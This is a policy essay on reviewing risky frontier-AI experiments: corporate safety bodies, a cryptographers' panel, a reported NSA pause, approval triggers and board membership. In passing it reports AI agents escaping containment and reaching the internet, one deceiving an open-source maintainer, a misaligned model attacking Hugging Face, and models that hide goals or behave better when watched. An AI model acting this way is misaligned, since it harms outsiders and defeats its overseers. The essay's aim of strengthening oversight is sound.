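Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic chose the first five trustees in 2023. They were the heads of a policy research institute and two global health charities, the interim head of an effective-altruism organization, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. They served one-year terms, and the trustees choose their own successors after consulting the company.

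Two of the five soon left because of possible conflicts with other work. Jason Matheny, the head of the policy institute, stepped down in late 2023. Christiano, the only trustee whose main work was technical AI safety, left in 2024 to work at the US government's AI safety institute. The trust chose Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

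Trustees who hold no shares have less reason than investors to put profit ahead of safety, and directors have power over a chief executive. But directors meet only a few times a year and deal with the whole business, so a plan for a cyber test would not normally reach them, let alone the trustees. Anthropic's disclosure of its cyber incidents in July 2026 did not mention a review by the directors or the trustees. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, so the trust's independence depends partly on the investors it is meant to balance.

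OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is much closer to the research. The company described it in December 2023 in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Staff who test a model give the group evidence about whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

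The group's members are employees, so they can see the tests and question the people who ran them, but their careers depend on the leaders they advise. The group also focuses more on whether models reach capability thresholds than on individual experiments. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model at the "High" level needed adequate safeguards before deployment, but only a model at the more extreme "Critical" level also needed them during development. A company could follow that rule and still run a badly contained test of a model below the Critical level.

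The Safety and Security Committee sits above that group. OpenAI's directors formed it in May 2024, and its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would oversee. Altman left that September, when the company made it an independent committee of directors. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency.

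OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block a model's release until the company addresses the committee's safety concerns. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made that power a condition of letting OpenAI restructure, so, unusually, a government had a reason to notice if a company weakened its own safety body. By then the committee also had a chair who understands the technology.

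Outsiders can't tell how the committee has used its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release or demanded changes, because its proceedings are confidential. It may have prevented serious harm or approved everything. Its authority also applies mainly to releases, and the prototype in the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released.

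### Cryptographers check an attack on encryption

A different kind of body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), appeared in November 2026. It is a panel of cryptographers who review new ways of attacking encryption and advise on how to disclose a break, tell the people affected and plan for replacements. Its website listed 21 members, including Dan Boneh of Stanford, Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT and Phong Nguyen of the French institute Inria. Most work at universities in the United States, Europe and Asia, and a few have positions in industry. Members serve in a personal capacity.

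Nobody has publicly explained who chose the members of the cryptographers' review group. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, pointed to the group's website in a post on X, then wrote that the group was independent and "not an Anthropic group". Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the website did not specify how the group picks its cases or whether it has any formal authority.

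The panel's first case came from Anthropic. Unreleased Claude models had produced several results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers, so the US government's new encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on them. One of the results was a faster quantum attack on some of these problems. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers on 30 November. Several of the panel's members were among the first readers.

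The panel released its assessment the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why a real advance in mathematics did not break the standards. The difficulty of the problem depends on the size *n* of each structured block and the number *k* of blocks. For a fixed *k*, the time the new attack needs grows roughly like *n* raised to the power of log *n*, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks, which raises the attack's exponent.

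The panel estimated that the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still much too slow to be practical. The panel expected the new attack to improve but couldn't say whether it would ever become practical. It advised organizations to continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support, and prepare to replace individual methods quickly. It also asked AI companies to share which systems had resisted attack and how much effort had gone into attacking them.

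This is the best example so far of specialists reviewing an AI company's results. In two weeks, the reviewers understood a new attack well enough to explain it to the public, and they used AI models to improve the attack and estimate its cost. A general ethics committee could not have done that. In *How to Respond Not if but When*, the technologist Knodel (2026) praised the group and called for more institutions like it, but noted that rumors of a catastrophic breakthrough were already circulating and that the appearance of a panel to handle such news made them worse.

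The panel reviewed the results only after Anthropic had them. It never had to decide whether anyone should look for an attack, how many people should have access to a partial result, or when the search should stop. If the models had found a practical attack, the panel could have helped limit the damage, but Anthropic would already have had the dangerous knowledge. Anthropic also decided what to send the panel and when. The panel's recommendations are not binding. In this case, the company had already chosen to publish, and the assessment gave it no reason to reconsider.

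The members had interests of their own. Many have spent their careers on lattices, and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design both standards under attack. Someone who designed a standard is well placed to judge an attack on it, but may also be slow to admit that the attack works. The assessment doesn't list the members who did the analysis. But anyone with the necessary training can check the assessment against the published papers, which is a better protection against bias than most of the other bodies offer.

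### The NSA reportedly asks for a pause

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced further findings on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the government and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. CIRG's November assessment covers only the lattice papers, so there is no comparable public review of these weaknesses.

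The National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, has reviewed AI cryptography research, at least informally. It reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays this account from the *New York Times*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

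Whether the companies obeyed is less certain. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused. Google's work stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. The joint statement did not mention a pause, and it repeated the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

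If the reports are right, the NSA stopped AI research while it was under way, which outside bodies have rarely done, and it did so without a published rule. A company can find it hard to refuse a request from an intelligence agency, particularly when the company also wants the government's cooperation over its next release.

The government had a reasonable case for intervening. VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials worried China might steal the work. The NSA has cryptographers who could judge the danger, and it could compare findings that several companies would not share with one another. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it.

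The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications but also breaks into other people's, and an unpublished weakness can help it break in. According to Geo News, it is considering a rule that would let it see any significant code-breaking result first. The people who run banks, hospitals and messaging services would want to hear about a weakness quickly, while the NSA might sometimes prefer to keep it secret. In this case, it issued a public warning on 2 December and told organizations how to protect themselves, sooner than even the companies had expected.

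Critics think a pause in one country can't work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the anonymous sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when Chinese models were by some estimates only 90 days behind American ones. Pausing may still be worthwhile if it gives organizations time to replace vulnerable encryption, but Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish replacing their own. A pause of a few months would not give slower organizations enough time.

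The NSA's review may extend well beyond cryptography. VandeHei reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that the system resembles "a secret regulatory regime". Outsiders don't know who makes those decisions or by what standard. The federal panel on dangerous pathogens was similarly opaque, although the public at least knew it existed.

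The agency has also considered requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. Reuters could not establish whether this would become a formal requirement or who would enforce it. Such a rule could shut out many of the people best able to check the results. At least five of the cryptographers on CIRG's list work in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany or France, and one of Reuters' sources said some foreign researchers could lose access to their own work.

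## Which AI experiments should need approval?

The NSA reportedly paused AI cryptography research without publishing a rule for which work the pause covered. Researchers need to know beforehand whether their experiment needs approval. The Common Rule's definitions covered many harmless interviews but not the tests that went wrong in 2026. An AI board needs a better trigger, the fact about an experiment that sends it to review.

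### Triggers based on the model

Computing power is the easiest trigger to measure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore exceed the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A developer knows these figures before training starts, so no one has to run a dangerous test to find out whether the rule applies.

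The same model can be used in both harmless and dangerous experiments. AISI didn't train anything in July 2026, so a rule about training would have missed its tests. A rule covering every use of a large model would make the board review harmless work such as spelling quizzes. Developers could also stay below the threshold by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by letting a model reason for longer during the test, which doesn't count towards training totals. Gold and Purves (2026) add in *Pushing the Limits* that a system just under the EU's threshold is hardly less risky than one just over it.

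In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on AI development with perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the *n* tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would score 8, and a better model would score lower. Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit would still apply to a developer who found a way to train an equally good model with less compute. But further training can make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and the score depends on which text the examiners choose.

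Requiring approval based on a model's capabilities targets the danger more directly. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. But Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, so a board that reviewed only Critical models would not have seen the July test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

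Developers also have some control over the result of a capability test, because a model with fewer tools or less time will score lower, even if nobody intends to cheat. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) considers capability along with who can use a system and how serious the consequences could be. It rates the design of genetic circuits as a moderate risk, for example, because somebody would have to do substantial further work to make a design dangerous. The paper describes its risk tiers as a rough guide, and a board would still have to judge each case.

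Another option is to review certain kinds of training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. Eight days earlier, an internal research model had escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A board that reviewed only evaluations would have missed that escape. OpenAI's rule would have covered the training run if it used reinforcement learning, but would not cover tests of a finished model.

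### Triggers based on what researchers do

A rule requiring approval for experiments with safeguards switched off would have caught every cyber test that went wrong in 2026, because all of them ran that way. It would miss a company that lets an unreleased model work on the company's own code with its normal safeguards on. It could also miss a new prototype that never had safeguards to remove, so the rule should apply whenever safeguards are absent, whatever the reason. Researchers could get around it by leaving a weak filter on. It would also cover a lot of harmless work, since students often experiment with small models that have no safeguards.

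Contact with the outside world is probably the most useful single trigger for requiring approval, because a model can't attack strangers it can't reach. Under this rule, AISI's tests and the Zurich team's experiment on Reddit would have needed approval. But if the board had asked on a form whether the model was connected to the internet, Anthropic's answer would have been wrong and OpenAI's would have been misleading. The board should therefore assume that a model can reach the outside world until someone has tried to do so from the model's environment and failed.

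OpenAI now seems to work on a similar assumption. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the July incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors every internal use that involves tools. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the same announcement, says that training takes place offline, that work stops automatically if monitors detect a model on the internet, and that research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These precautions would limit the damage from a wrong answer on the form, though a fast agent can take many actions in 35 seconds.

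Requiring approval for experiments that involve people without their knowledge would have covered the Reddit and Facebook experiments. The rule would be less helpful for research that reuses data. According to HHS guidance, AI often uses medical records or social media posts collected for another purpose, and such reuse often falls under an exemption in the Common Rule. If the board reviewed all such reuse, it would have to review a large share of AI research, much of it harmless. Companies could also evade the rule by mentioning experiments deep in their terms of service, so the board should ask whether people actually know what is happening to them.

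A trigger for dangerous results would cover a search for encryption flaws, which could fall outside every other trigger. It is the hardest trigger to apply, because researchers don't know what they will find and can describe almost any search as defensive. They also tend to judge the danger themselves. For example, *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do biological work that could be misused. Its developers acknowledged that publishing it could draw attention to dangerous abilities, and they left out the prompt for a task on evading screening. They decided that the benefits of publishing outweighed the remaining risk, and may well have been right, but they had an interest in publishing.

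It makes sense to consider an experiment's possible results before it begins, partly for legal reasons. According to *Governing AI R&D* (2025), the main obstacle to classifying AI research in the United States is that the government may stop someone from publishing only under very narrow conditions. Rules that require approval for research are mainly constrained by the limits on how agencies make regulations. An agency can work within those limits by following the right procedure, if Congress has given it the authority.

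### Risk instead of "research"

Each of these triggers misses something, so there is reason to combine them. Friesen and colleagues propose the broadest combination, which is to review health projects based on their risk and uncertainty, not on whether they are labeled "research". In a case described by Relias Media, hospitals used an algorithm to identify patients with complex health needs, and it underestimated the future needs of Black patients. No IRB oversaw it because the hospitals were using it to manage care, even though the label made no difference to the risk patients faced.

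Including uncertainty is particularly useful for frontier AI, because a company may honestly believe that a new model is unlikely to escape and still have little evidence either way. If only estimated risk counted, the board would not review that company's test. But "risk and uncertainty" is vague, and cautious university administrators could read it as covering nearly everything, as they did with "generalizable knowledge".

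For health care, Eto, Miller, Lifson and colleagues (2026) match review to a project's stage of development and its potential effect on people. That suits a diagnostic tool, which can do little harm until doctors start to rely on it. Frontier models can become dangerous at an earlier stage, when people may understand them least. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that a highly capable model meant only for internal research was the main cause of the attack.

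Gold and Purves, of University College London, offer a more practical method in their proposal on the environmental effects of computing. They looked for the research ethics policies of 24 leading British universities and found 22. Thirteen of these mentioned the environment, but the policies typically did not specify how much harm would bring a project to the committee. Gold and Purves would replace the general wording with four questions: whether the research needs specialist hardware, such as graphics processors; whether it uses cloud computing for scale or convenience; whether its methods need much more computing or storage than ordinary desktop software; and whether it uses services that depend on any of these, such as large language models. A single yes would send the project to review, and the committee would weigh harm against benefit only after that.

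Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer and leave less room for wishful thinking. But these questions would flag too much research. For example, a historian who asks a chatbot to transcribe old letters would have to answer yes to the last one. Gold and Purves know that researchers may ignore unrealistic rules, and they say that only practice will show whether they have set the right threshold.

An AI board could use the same format with different questions. Could the model reach any computer, account or person outside the experiment? Will it run without its usual safeguards, or will researchers train it to behave badly? Could the experiment affect people who haven't agreed to it? Could the results help somebody cause serious harm? Is the model much stronger than any the organization has already tested under the same conditions? If all five answers were clearly no, the project would need no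 approval. A yes or a "don't know" would send it to one member of the board, who would decide whether it needed further review. Allowing "don't know" takes account of the uncertainty that worried Friesen and colleagues.

### Whom should review protect?

*AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, from PRIM&R, an American association for people who work in research ethics, argues that the most serious danger in AI research is to the people on whom others later use the AI. Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas propose protecting such people, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026). They would add an "object of research" alongside the Belmont Report's human subject, extending protection to a system's direct users, third parties on whom it acts, and populations affected by its widespread use. They consider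 the report's principles of respect, beneficence and justice a poor match for AI without this change.

Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, have suggested that the Belmont Report would translate well to AI research. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the NIST researchers were mainly concerned with AI studies that have human subjects. The report's principles fit a volunteer in a persuasion trial fairly well, but they offer little guidance on an open-source software maintainer who never enrolled in a study.

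Including third parties would fix the main gap in the Common Rule. The third group, populations affected by widespread use, would be a poor trigger for review because almost any successful AI system might affect a population. It would work better for the board to consider this group after something else about the experiment had triggered review.

Llopis and colleagues would also keep the four tiers of the EU's AI Act, from minimal risk to prohibited, but have expert boards assign new cases to a tier by comparing them with earlier decisions. This responds to a criticism by the legal scholar Martin Ebers, cited in *Bounding the Black Box*, that the Act's categories are fixed in advance and that companies largely certify themselves. If one board decided that an agent with access to a shared software store counted as connected to the internet, later boards could follow that decision without waiting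 for a new law.

Precedent works only if boards publish their decisions, which companies may resist. Old decisions could also mislead, because a sandbox that contained last year's agent may not contain this year's. Boards should therefore record which model they considered and what evidence they saw. They would also need a way to settle disagreements, given how differently 43 clinics treated the same ordinary study.

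Even people who want to protect groups disagree about which body should do it. In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) agree that researchers should prevent harm to groups and that communities at risk should be able to protect their interests. But they reject a proposal to make large changes to IRBs for this purpose. Margaret Levi and David Magnus, two of the paper's four authors, helped to create Stanford's separate review of risks to society. Avoiding large changes to IRBs makes sense for AI too, since IRBs are already busy and few of their members know how to test a sandbox.

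A more unusual proposal would protect the AI systems themselves. A writer on an internet forum suggests that companies might eventually adopt an IRB-like policy for experiments on AI, for two reasons. First, some models may turn out to have welfare, in which case deceiving them, altering their internal workings or putting them in distressing situations could be bad for them. Second, people may someday want to make a deal with an AI that has different goals from theirs, and a model that has learned that researchers often make false offers in tests would have little reason to trust a real one.

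The writer suggests asking the model for consent. A company could let a model refuse a small share of experiments, perhaps 1 percent. It could also interview many copies and cancel an experiment if enough of them objected. But the writer points out that a model hiding its goals would refuse the experiments most likely to expose them, and its copies might coordinate their answers. Full disclosure is also a problem, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. The writer suggests being honest about at least a few subjects, such as deals, and telling the model the truth afterwards when that takes little effort.

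The writer is tentative about the proposal and doesn't want companies to adopt it immediately. The writer thinks current models are unlikely to have morally important welfare, and that their treatment in everyday use may matter much more than their treatment in experiments. Extra paperwork could also hold back safety research. These doubts are good reasons not to make AI welfare a trigger for approval, since nearly every safety test deceives a model or puts it under pressure. A board could still ask about welfare in experiments it reviews anyway. Being honest with a model can sometimes also make a test safer for people, as Anthropic learned after falsely telling its models that they were offline.

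### Sorting the five kinds of experiment

AI review boards can adapt the Common Rule's three levels of scrutiny. Researchers would go ahead with an exempt experiment once they had answered the screening questions, one or two qualified board members would handle expedited review, and the whole board would meet for full review.

| Experiment | Level | Reason | A detail that would change the level |
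|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model to have a bad trait, entirely in simulation | Exempt | The model has nothing real to damage, and anyone can download a more capable one | Using a frontier model, which somebody might steal or later connect to real tools, makes it expedited |
| Capability evaluation without safeguards, in a sealed sandbox | Expedited | Outsiders are at risk only if containment fails, and a security engineer can check it | Internet access makes it full |
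| Persuasion trial with adult volunteers who know its purpose | Expedited | Volunteers can refuse, and researchers can correct false beliefs afterwards | Using people who don't know they are taking part makes it full |
| Automated search for dangerous knowledge | Full | Containment can't make a dangerous discovery safe | Searching for known flaws in a practice system makes it expedited |
| Heavy internal use of a stronger unreleased model | Full, once per model | Agents work for months near real code and passwords | Use without tools makes it expedited |

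Bad-trait research needs its own level because the screening questions would otherwise send all of it to a board member. If the only question answered yes is about bad behavior or missing safeguards, and the model is small and confined to a simulation, the researchers should be able to go ahead. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), for example, needs no board because its experiments used artificial prompts, public datasets and agents moving around simulated grids. On the conference checklist, the researchers wrote that IRB approval did not apply because the work involved no human subjects. That was correct, but a team running a cyber test on the open internet could have given the same answer.

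Internal use fits an approval requirement least well, because nobody could approve every task that employees give an agent. Instead, before staff first gave a stronger model access to real tools, the board would decide once what the model may access and who monitors it. Everyday tasks within those conditions would need no further approval. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* already treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release, with its own tests and monitoring, so companies could tell when this review is due.

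A single detail, such as internet access, can change who needs to approve an experiment. Suppose AISI had planned its July test with all the necessary tools already loaded into a sealed network. A security engineer could have tested the connections to confirm they were closed and approved the test within days. But if the agents were allowed to download tools from the internet, they could also reach people and companies online, and the whole board would have to decide whether the results justified that risk. Matching the level of review to the risk would encourage safer designs, because researchers who wanted a quick answer would have a reason to load the tools in advance.

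A borderline case is a sandbox that has no direct internet access but can fetch software from a shared store, which gets it from outside. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a store of this kind, even though researchers could honestly describe such a test as offline. If the researchers copy the files they need in advance and cut the store's connection, a single reviewer could approve the test. Otherwise it should go to the full board, even if the store is designed to permit only downloads, because the agents may find a flaw that its designers missed.

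### Would review burden safety research most?

Safety researchers switch off safeguards, train models to misbehave and encourage agents to escape to learn what could go wrong. A company that trains a stronger model and puts it to work may do none of these things on purpose. If review depended on visible signs of danger, it would fall most heavily on safety researchers. A developer could then avoid review by not testing its model, much as hospitals needed approval to study the Michigan checklist but not to use it.

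Some safety research is already difficult for ethical and practical reasons. *BioTIER* (2026) describes studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology as "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained", and concludes that they can't replace tests of the model alone. But it also notes a gap between the knowledge models show on those tests and what people can do in a laboratory with their help. If review made studies with people even harder, researchers would probably rely more on the cheaper tests and learn less about the danger.

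Approval requirements would burden outside researchers more than companies. A 40-hour application would take one person at a small nonprofit a full week, but would make little difference to a large developer. A review board would also add to the restrictions that outsiders already face from AI companies. A team writing for Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies and noted that many companies block certain requests and limit what their models can do, which can stop researchers from uncovering safety problems.

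The strongest reply is that good intentions didn't protect anyone in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all trying to measure dangerous abilities when their tests reached outsiders. An agent that breaks into a company's servers does the same harm whether or not it is part of a safety test. Medical researchers also try to help people, and Beecher's examples showed long ago that good intentions were not enough.

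Badly contained tests can also delay safety research more than review would. After its July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could not announce the return of most of its work until October. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, EconoTimes reports. If a two-week review had prevented the incident, it would have taken far less time than either organization's safety work lost. Precautions also require continuing resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent, which OpenAI accepted without any review board requiring it.

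Choosing the right triggers for review can remove much of the remaining unfairness. If using a stronger model internally requires full review, a company can't avoid review by not testing the model. Most academic safety research uses small models in simulations and would be exempt. The stricter levels of review would apply mainly to a few well-funded organizations whose agents can do real damage.

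People are more likely to blame a board for a test that goes wrong than for one that never happens, so members may demand too much caution, as many IRBs have. A partial remedy is to require every organization that applies to run a safety test to explain what it will do with the model if the board refuses. If it would release the model anyway, refusing the test might protect a few bystanders but expose many more people to harm after the release. In that case, the board should look for a safer way to run the test before it considers refusing.

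## Who should have a seat, and who should appoint them?

A board can suggest a safer way to run a test only if some of its members understand how the test works. It also needs members who gain nothing if the test goes ahead. Few people meet both conditions, because many of those who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies, or need their permission to study the models.

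### Insiders, experts, officials and the public

Company employees know things about a system that an outsider could hardly learn in a two-week review. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) notes that employees can also get information from colleagues and understand how the company really works. It mentions an internal committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An article in Lawfare argues that companies need independent oversight within their teams as well as among their directors, because having it only among directors has proved ineffective. Official guidance generally expects insiders to decide. For example, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), from Australia's intelligence and cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, is mainly for the senior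 leaders who authorize cyber tests, such as chief information security officers.

But insiders often have to interpret uncertain evidence when their employer has a strong interest in the answer. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released without certain extra safeguards. OpenAI said a model with high cyber risk needed them only if it could also work independently for long periods, and the company believed this one could not. It relied on indirect tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. A watchdog group claimed the release broke California's AI safety law. The experts may have been right, but they all worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and one other executive decided whether to deploy a model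 and had to inform the directors and trustees before going ahead, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Outside specialists could bring much of the same knowledge without working for the applicant. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes private auditors with deep, secure access to companies' confidential information, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework" or on governments to have all the necessary expertise. Specialists have a good claim to most of the seats, because many of the questions that mattered in 2026 had technical answers. An engineer could have tested whether Anthropic's connection was closed, and other people's opinions on that point would have been of little use. Specialists can also redesign a test that other members could only accept or refuse. But they may share the habits of their field, as AISI did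 when it followed common practice and gave its agents open internet access.

Government specialists with security clearances usually have no financial stake in the applicant. They can read intelligence about who might exploit a discovery, and compare work that rival companies keep secret from one another. Britain has shown that a government can hire such people. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies, and found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But AISI can't legally compel a company to share a model. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let AISI test their new models.

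In the United States, Third Way's *Check Before Launch* (2026) argues, the $15 million budget of CAISI, the government's AI testing center, is too small for reliable and systematic assessment. It also describes a June 2026 order that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. The order came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. A government appointee is therefore useful only if they have worked on the systems under review.

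People whom an experiment could harm have a claim to a seat even if they know nothing about AI. A company can't get consent from every possible victim, but it could at least hear from a few people in the same position before it starts. An article in Just Security proposes "user councils", along with oversight boards, watchdogs and academic laboratories, as a counterweight to companies and governments. But users are a poor substitute for bystanders. A company's customers may benefit from a more capable model, while the open-source maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had no dealings with AISI.

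The case for a mixed board is that specialists can estimate a risk, while lay members can help decide whether strangers should have to bear it. But lay members of hospital review boards often say little and concentrate on the consent form, so a mixed board should give them a specific job and more than one seat. A company's employees are most useful as witnesses. The board can question them at length, but they shouldn't vote on their own company's test.

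### What the published designs require

Jordan took written principles and a public register of projects from IRBs. The levels of risk and the federal board for the most serious cases came from biosafety committees. Jordan noted that veterinarians had gained influence on the committees that review animal experiments, and wanted experts in AI programming to have real power too. Jordan's proposed committee would have at least seven members with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one community member from outside the institution. If people took part in an experiment, the ethics committee would also have to approve it.

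Jordan's design gives outsiders less weight than the biosafety committees it imitates. Those committees need two unaffiliated members out of five, while Jordan requires only one in seven. Jordan would also have the committee answer narrow questions about harm and not review research methods. That would prevent pointless arguments about statistics, but it could also keep the committee from reviewing dangerous choices of method. AISI's decision to connect its agents to the internet was such a choice, and it put strangers at risk.

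Jordan would add someone to speak "for" AI as its capabilities increase, much as animal-welfare advocates speak for laboratory animals. If models turn out to have interests, someone should represent them. For now, a small board would do better to give that seat to someone the experiment could harm.

*How Institutional Review Boards Can Reduce AI Risks*, a 2021 article from the engineers' association IEEE, summarizes another design from the *Harvard Business Review*. The design calls for engineers and product designers, lawyers and security officers, ethicists, specialists in the particular application, and at least one unaffiliated expert. Because even the unaffiliated member is an expert, a company could follow the list exactly and have nobody who speaks for the public or for possible victims.

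Schuett and colleagues recommend no single design, because they think the right one depends on the board's responsibilities. They found that most boards have between 10 and 20 members. Larger boards can take more cases and include more kinds of people, while smaller ones reach agreement more easily. Conflicts of interest do more damage on a small board. Two members with shares in the applicant make up 40 percent of a board of five but only 10 percent of a board of 20. They also advise companies to consider seniority, since directors and executives may take senior people more seriously, but they note that junior people often do the actual work. They add that a company could use celebrities on its board for publicity.

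In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) focus on protecting members after they are appointed. They want funding that the company can't take back, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, members from around the world, and a board that controls its own membership. Yoshino and Lemos both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they are recommending features of an institution they belong to, but they also know from experience how a company can put pressure on such a board.

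Staggered terms slow any attempt to take over a board. If six members serve three-year terms and two terms end each year, a company that controlled every new appointment would still need two rounds to replace a majority. Yoshino and Lemos contrast this with Anthropic's trust, whose members serve one-year terms under an agreement the company has not published. Removal "for cause" would cover misconduct, such as hiding a conflict of interest, but would not cover a vote against a popular project.

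Worldwide membership makes more sense for AI tests than for most research, because an AI agent can reach computers in any country. Still, a handful of members can't represent the world. None of these protections would help if a member secretly hoped for a job at the company, so the board also needs rules for each seat.

### Six seats and their conflicts

The containment engineer makes sure that a sandbox is sealed and that somebody can stop the test. *Securing AI testing environments* describes much of this job. It advises organizations to work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, to use credentials that expire quickly, and to test emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Banks, cloud providers, universities and security companies all employ people who can do this work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident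 Technical Report* says the company engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and worked with METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. If a company can find such people after an accident, it could probably find them before one. The usual conflict of interest is commercial, because an engineer's employer may sell services to the applicant or hope to. There is also a conflict if someone who built a test environment is asked to approve it, so nobody should do both.

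A specialist in the hazard can explain what a dangerous result would mean outside the laboratory. Depending on the experiment, this might be a virologist, a cryptographer, or someone who investigates break-ins for a national cybersecurity agency. Without one, a board may miss a danger, or treat information found in any textbook as secret. These specialists sometimes have a professional stake in the result, since an alarming finding can bring their field attention and money.

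Another seat should go to an AI researcher from outside the project, who can question the applicant's account of what the model is likely to do and may know a safer way to answer the same question. Universities and nonprofits employ many suitable people, but they may need the applicant's goodwill to study its models and so hesitate to vote against its test. Stanford HAI notes that AI safety researchers lack the legal protections available to people who look for flaws in traditional software. Shares can bias a reviewer in either direction, because someone who owns part of a rival company benefits if the applicant is delayed.

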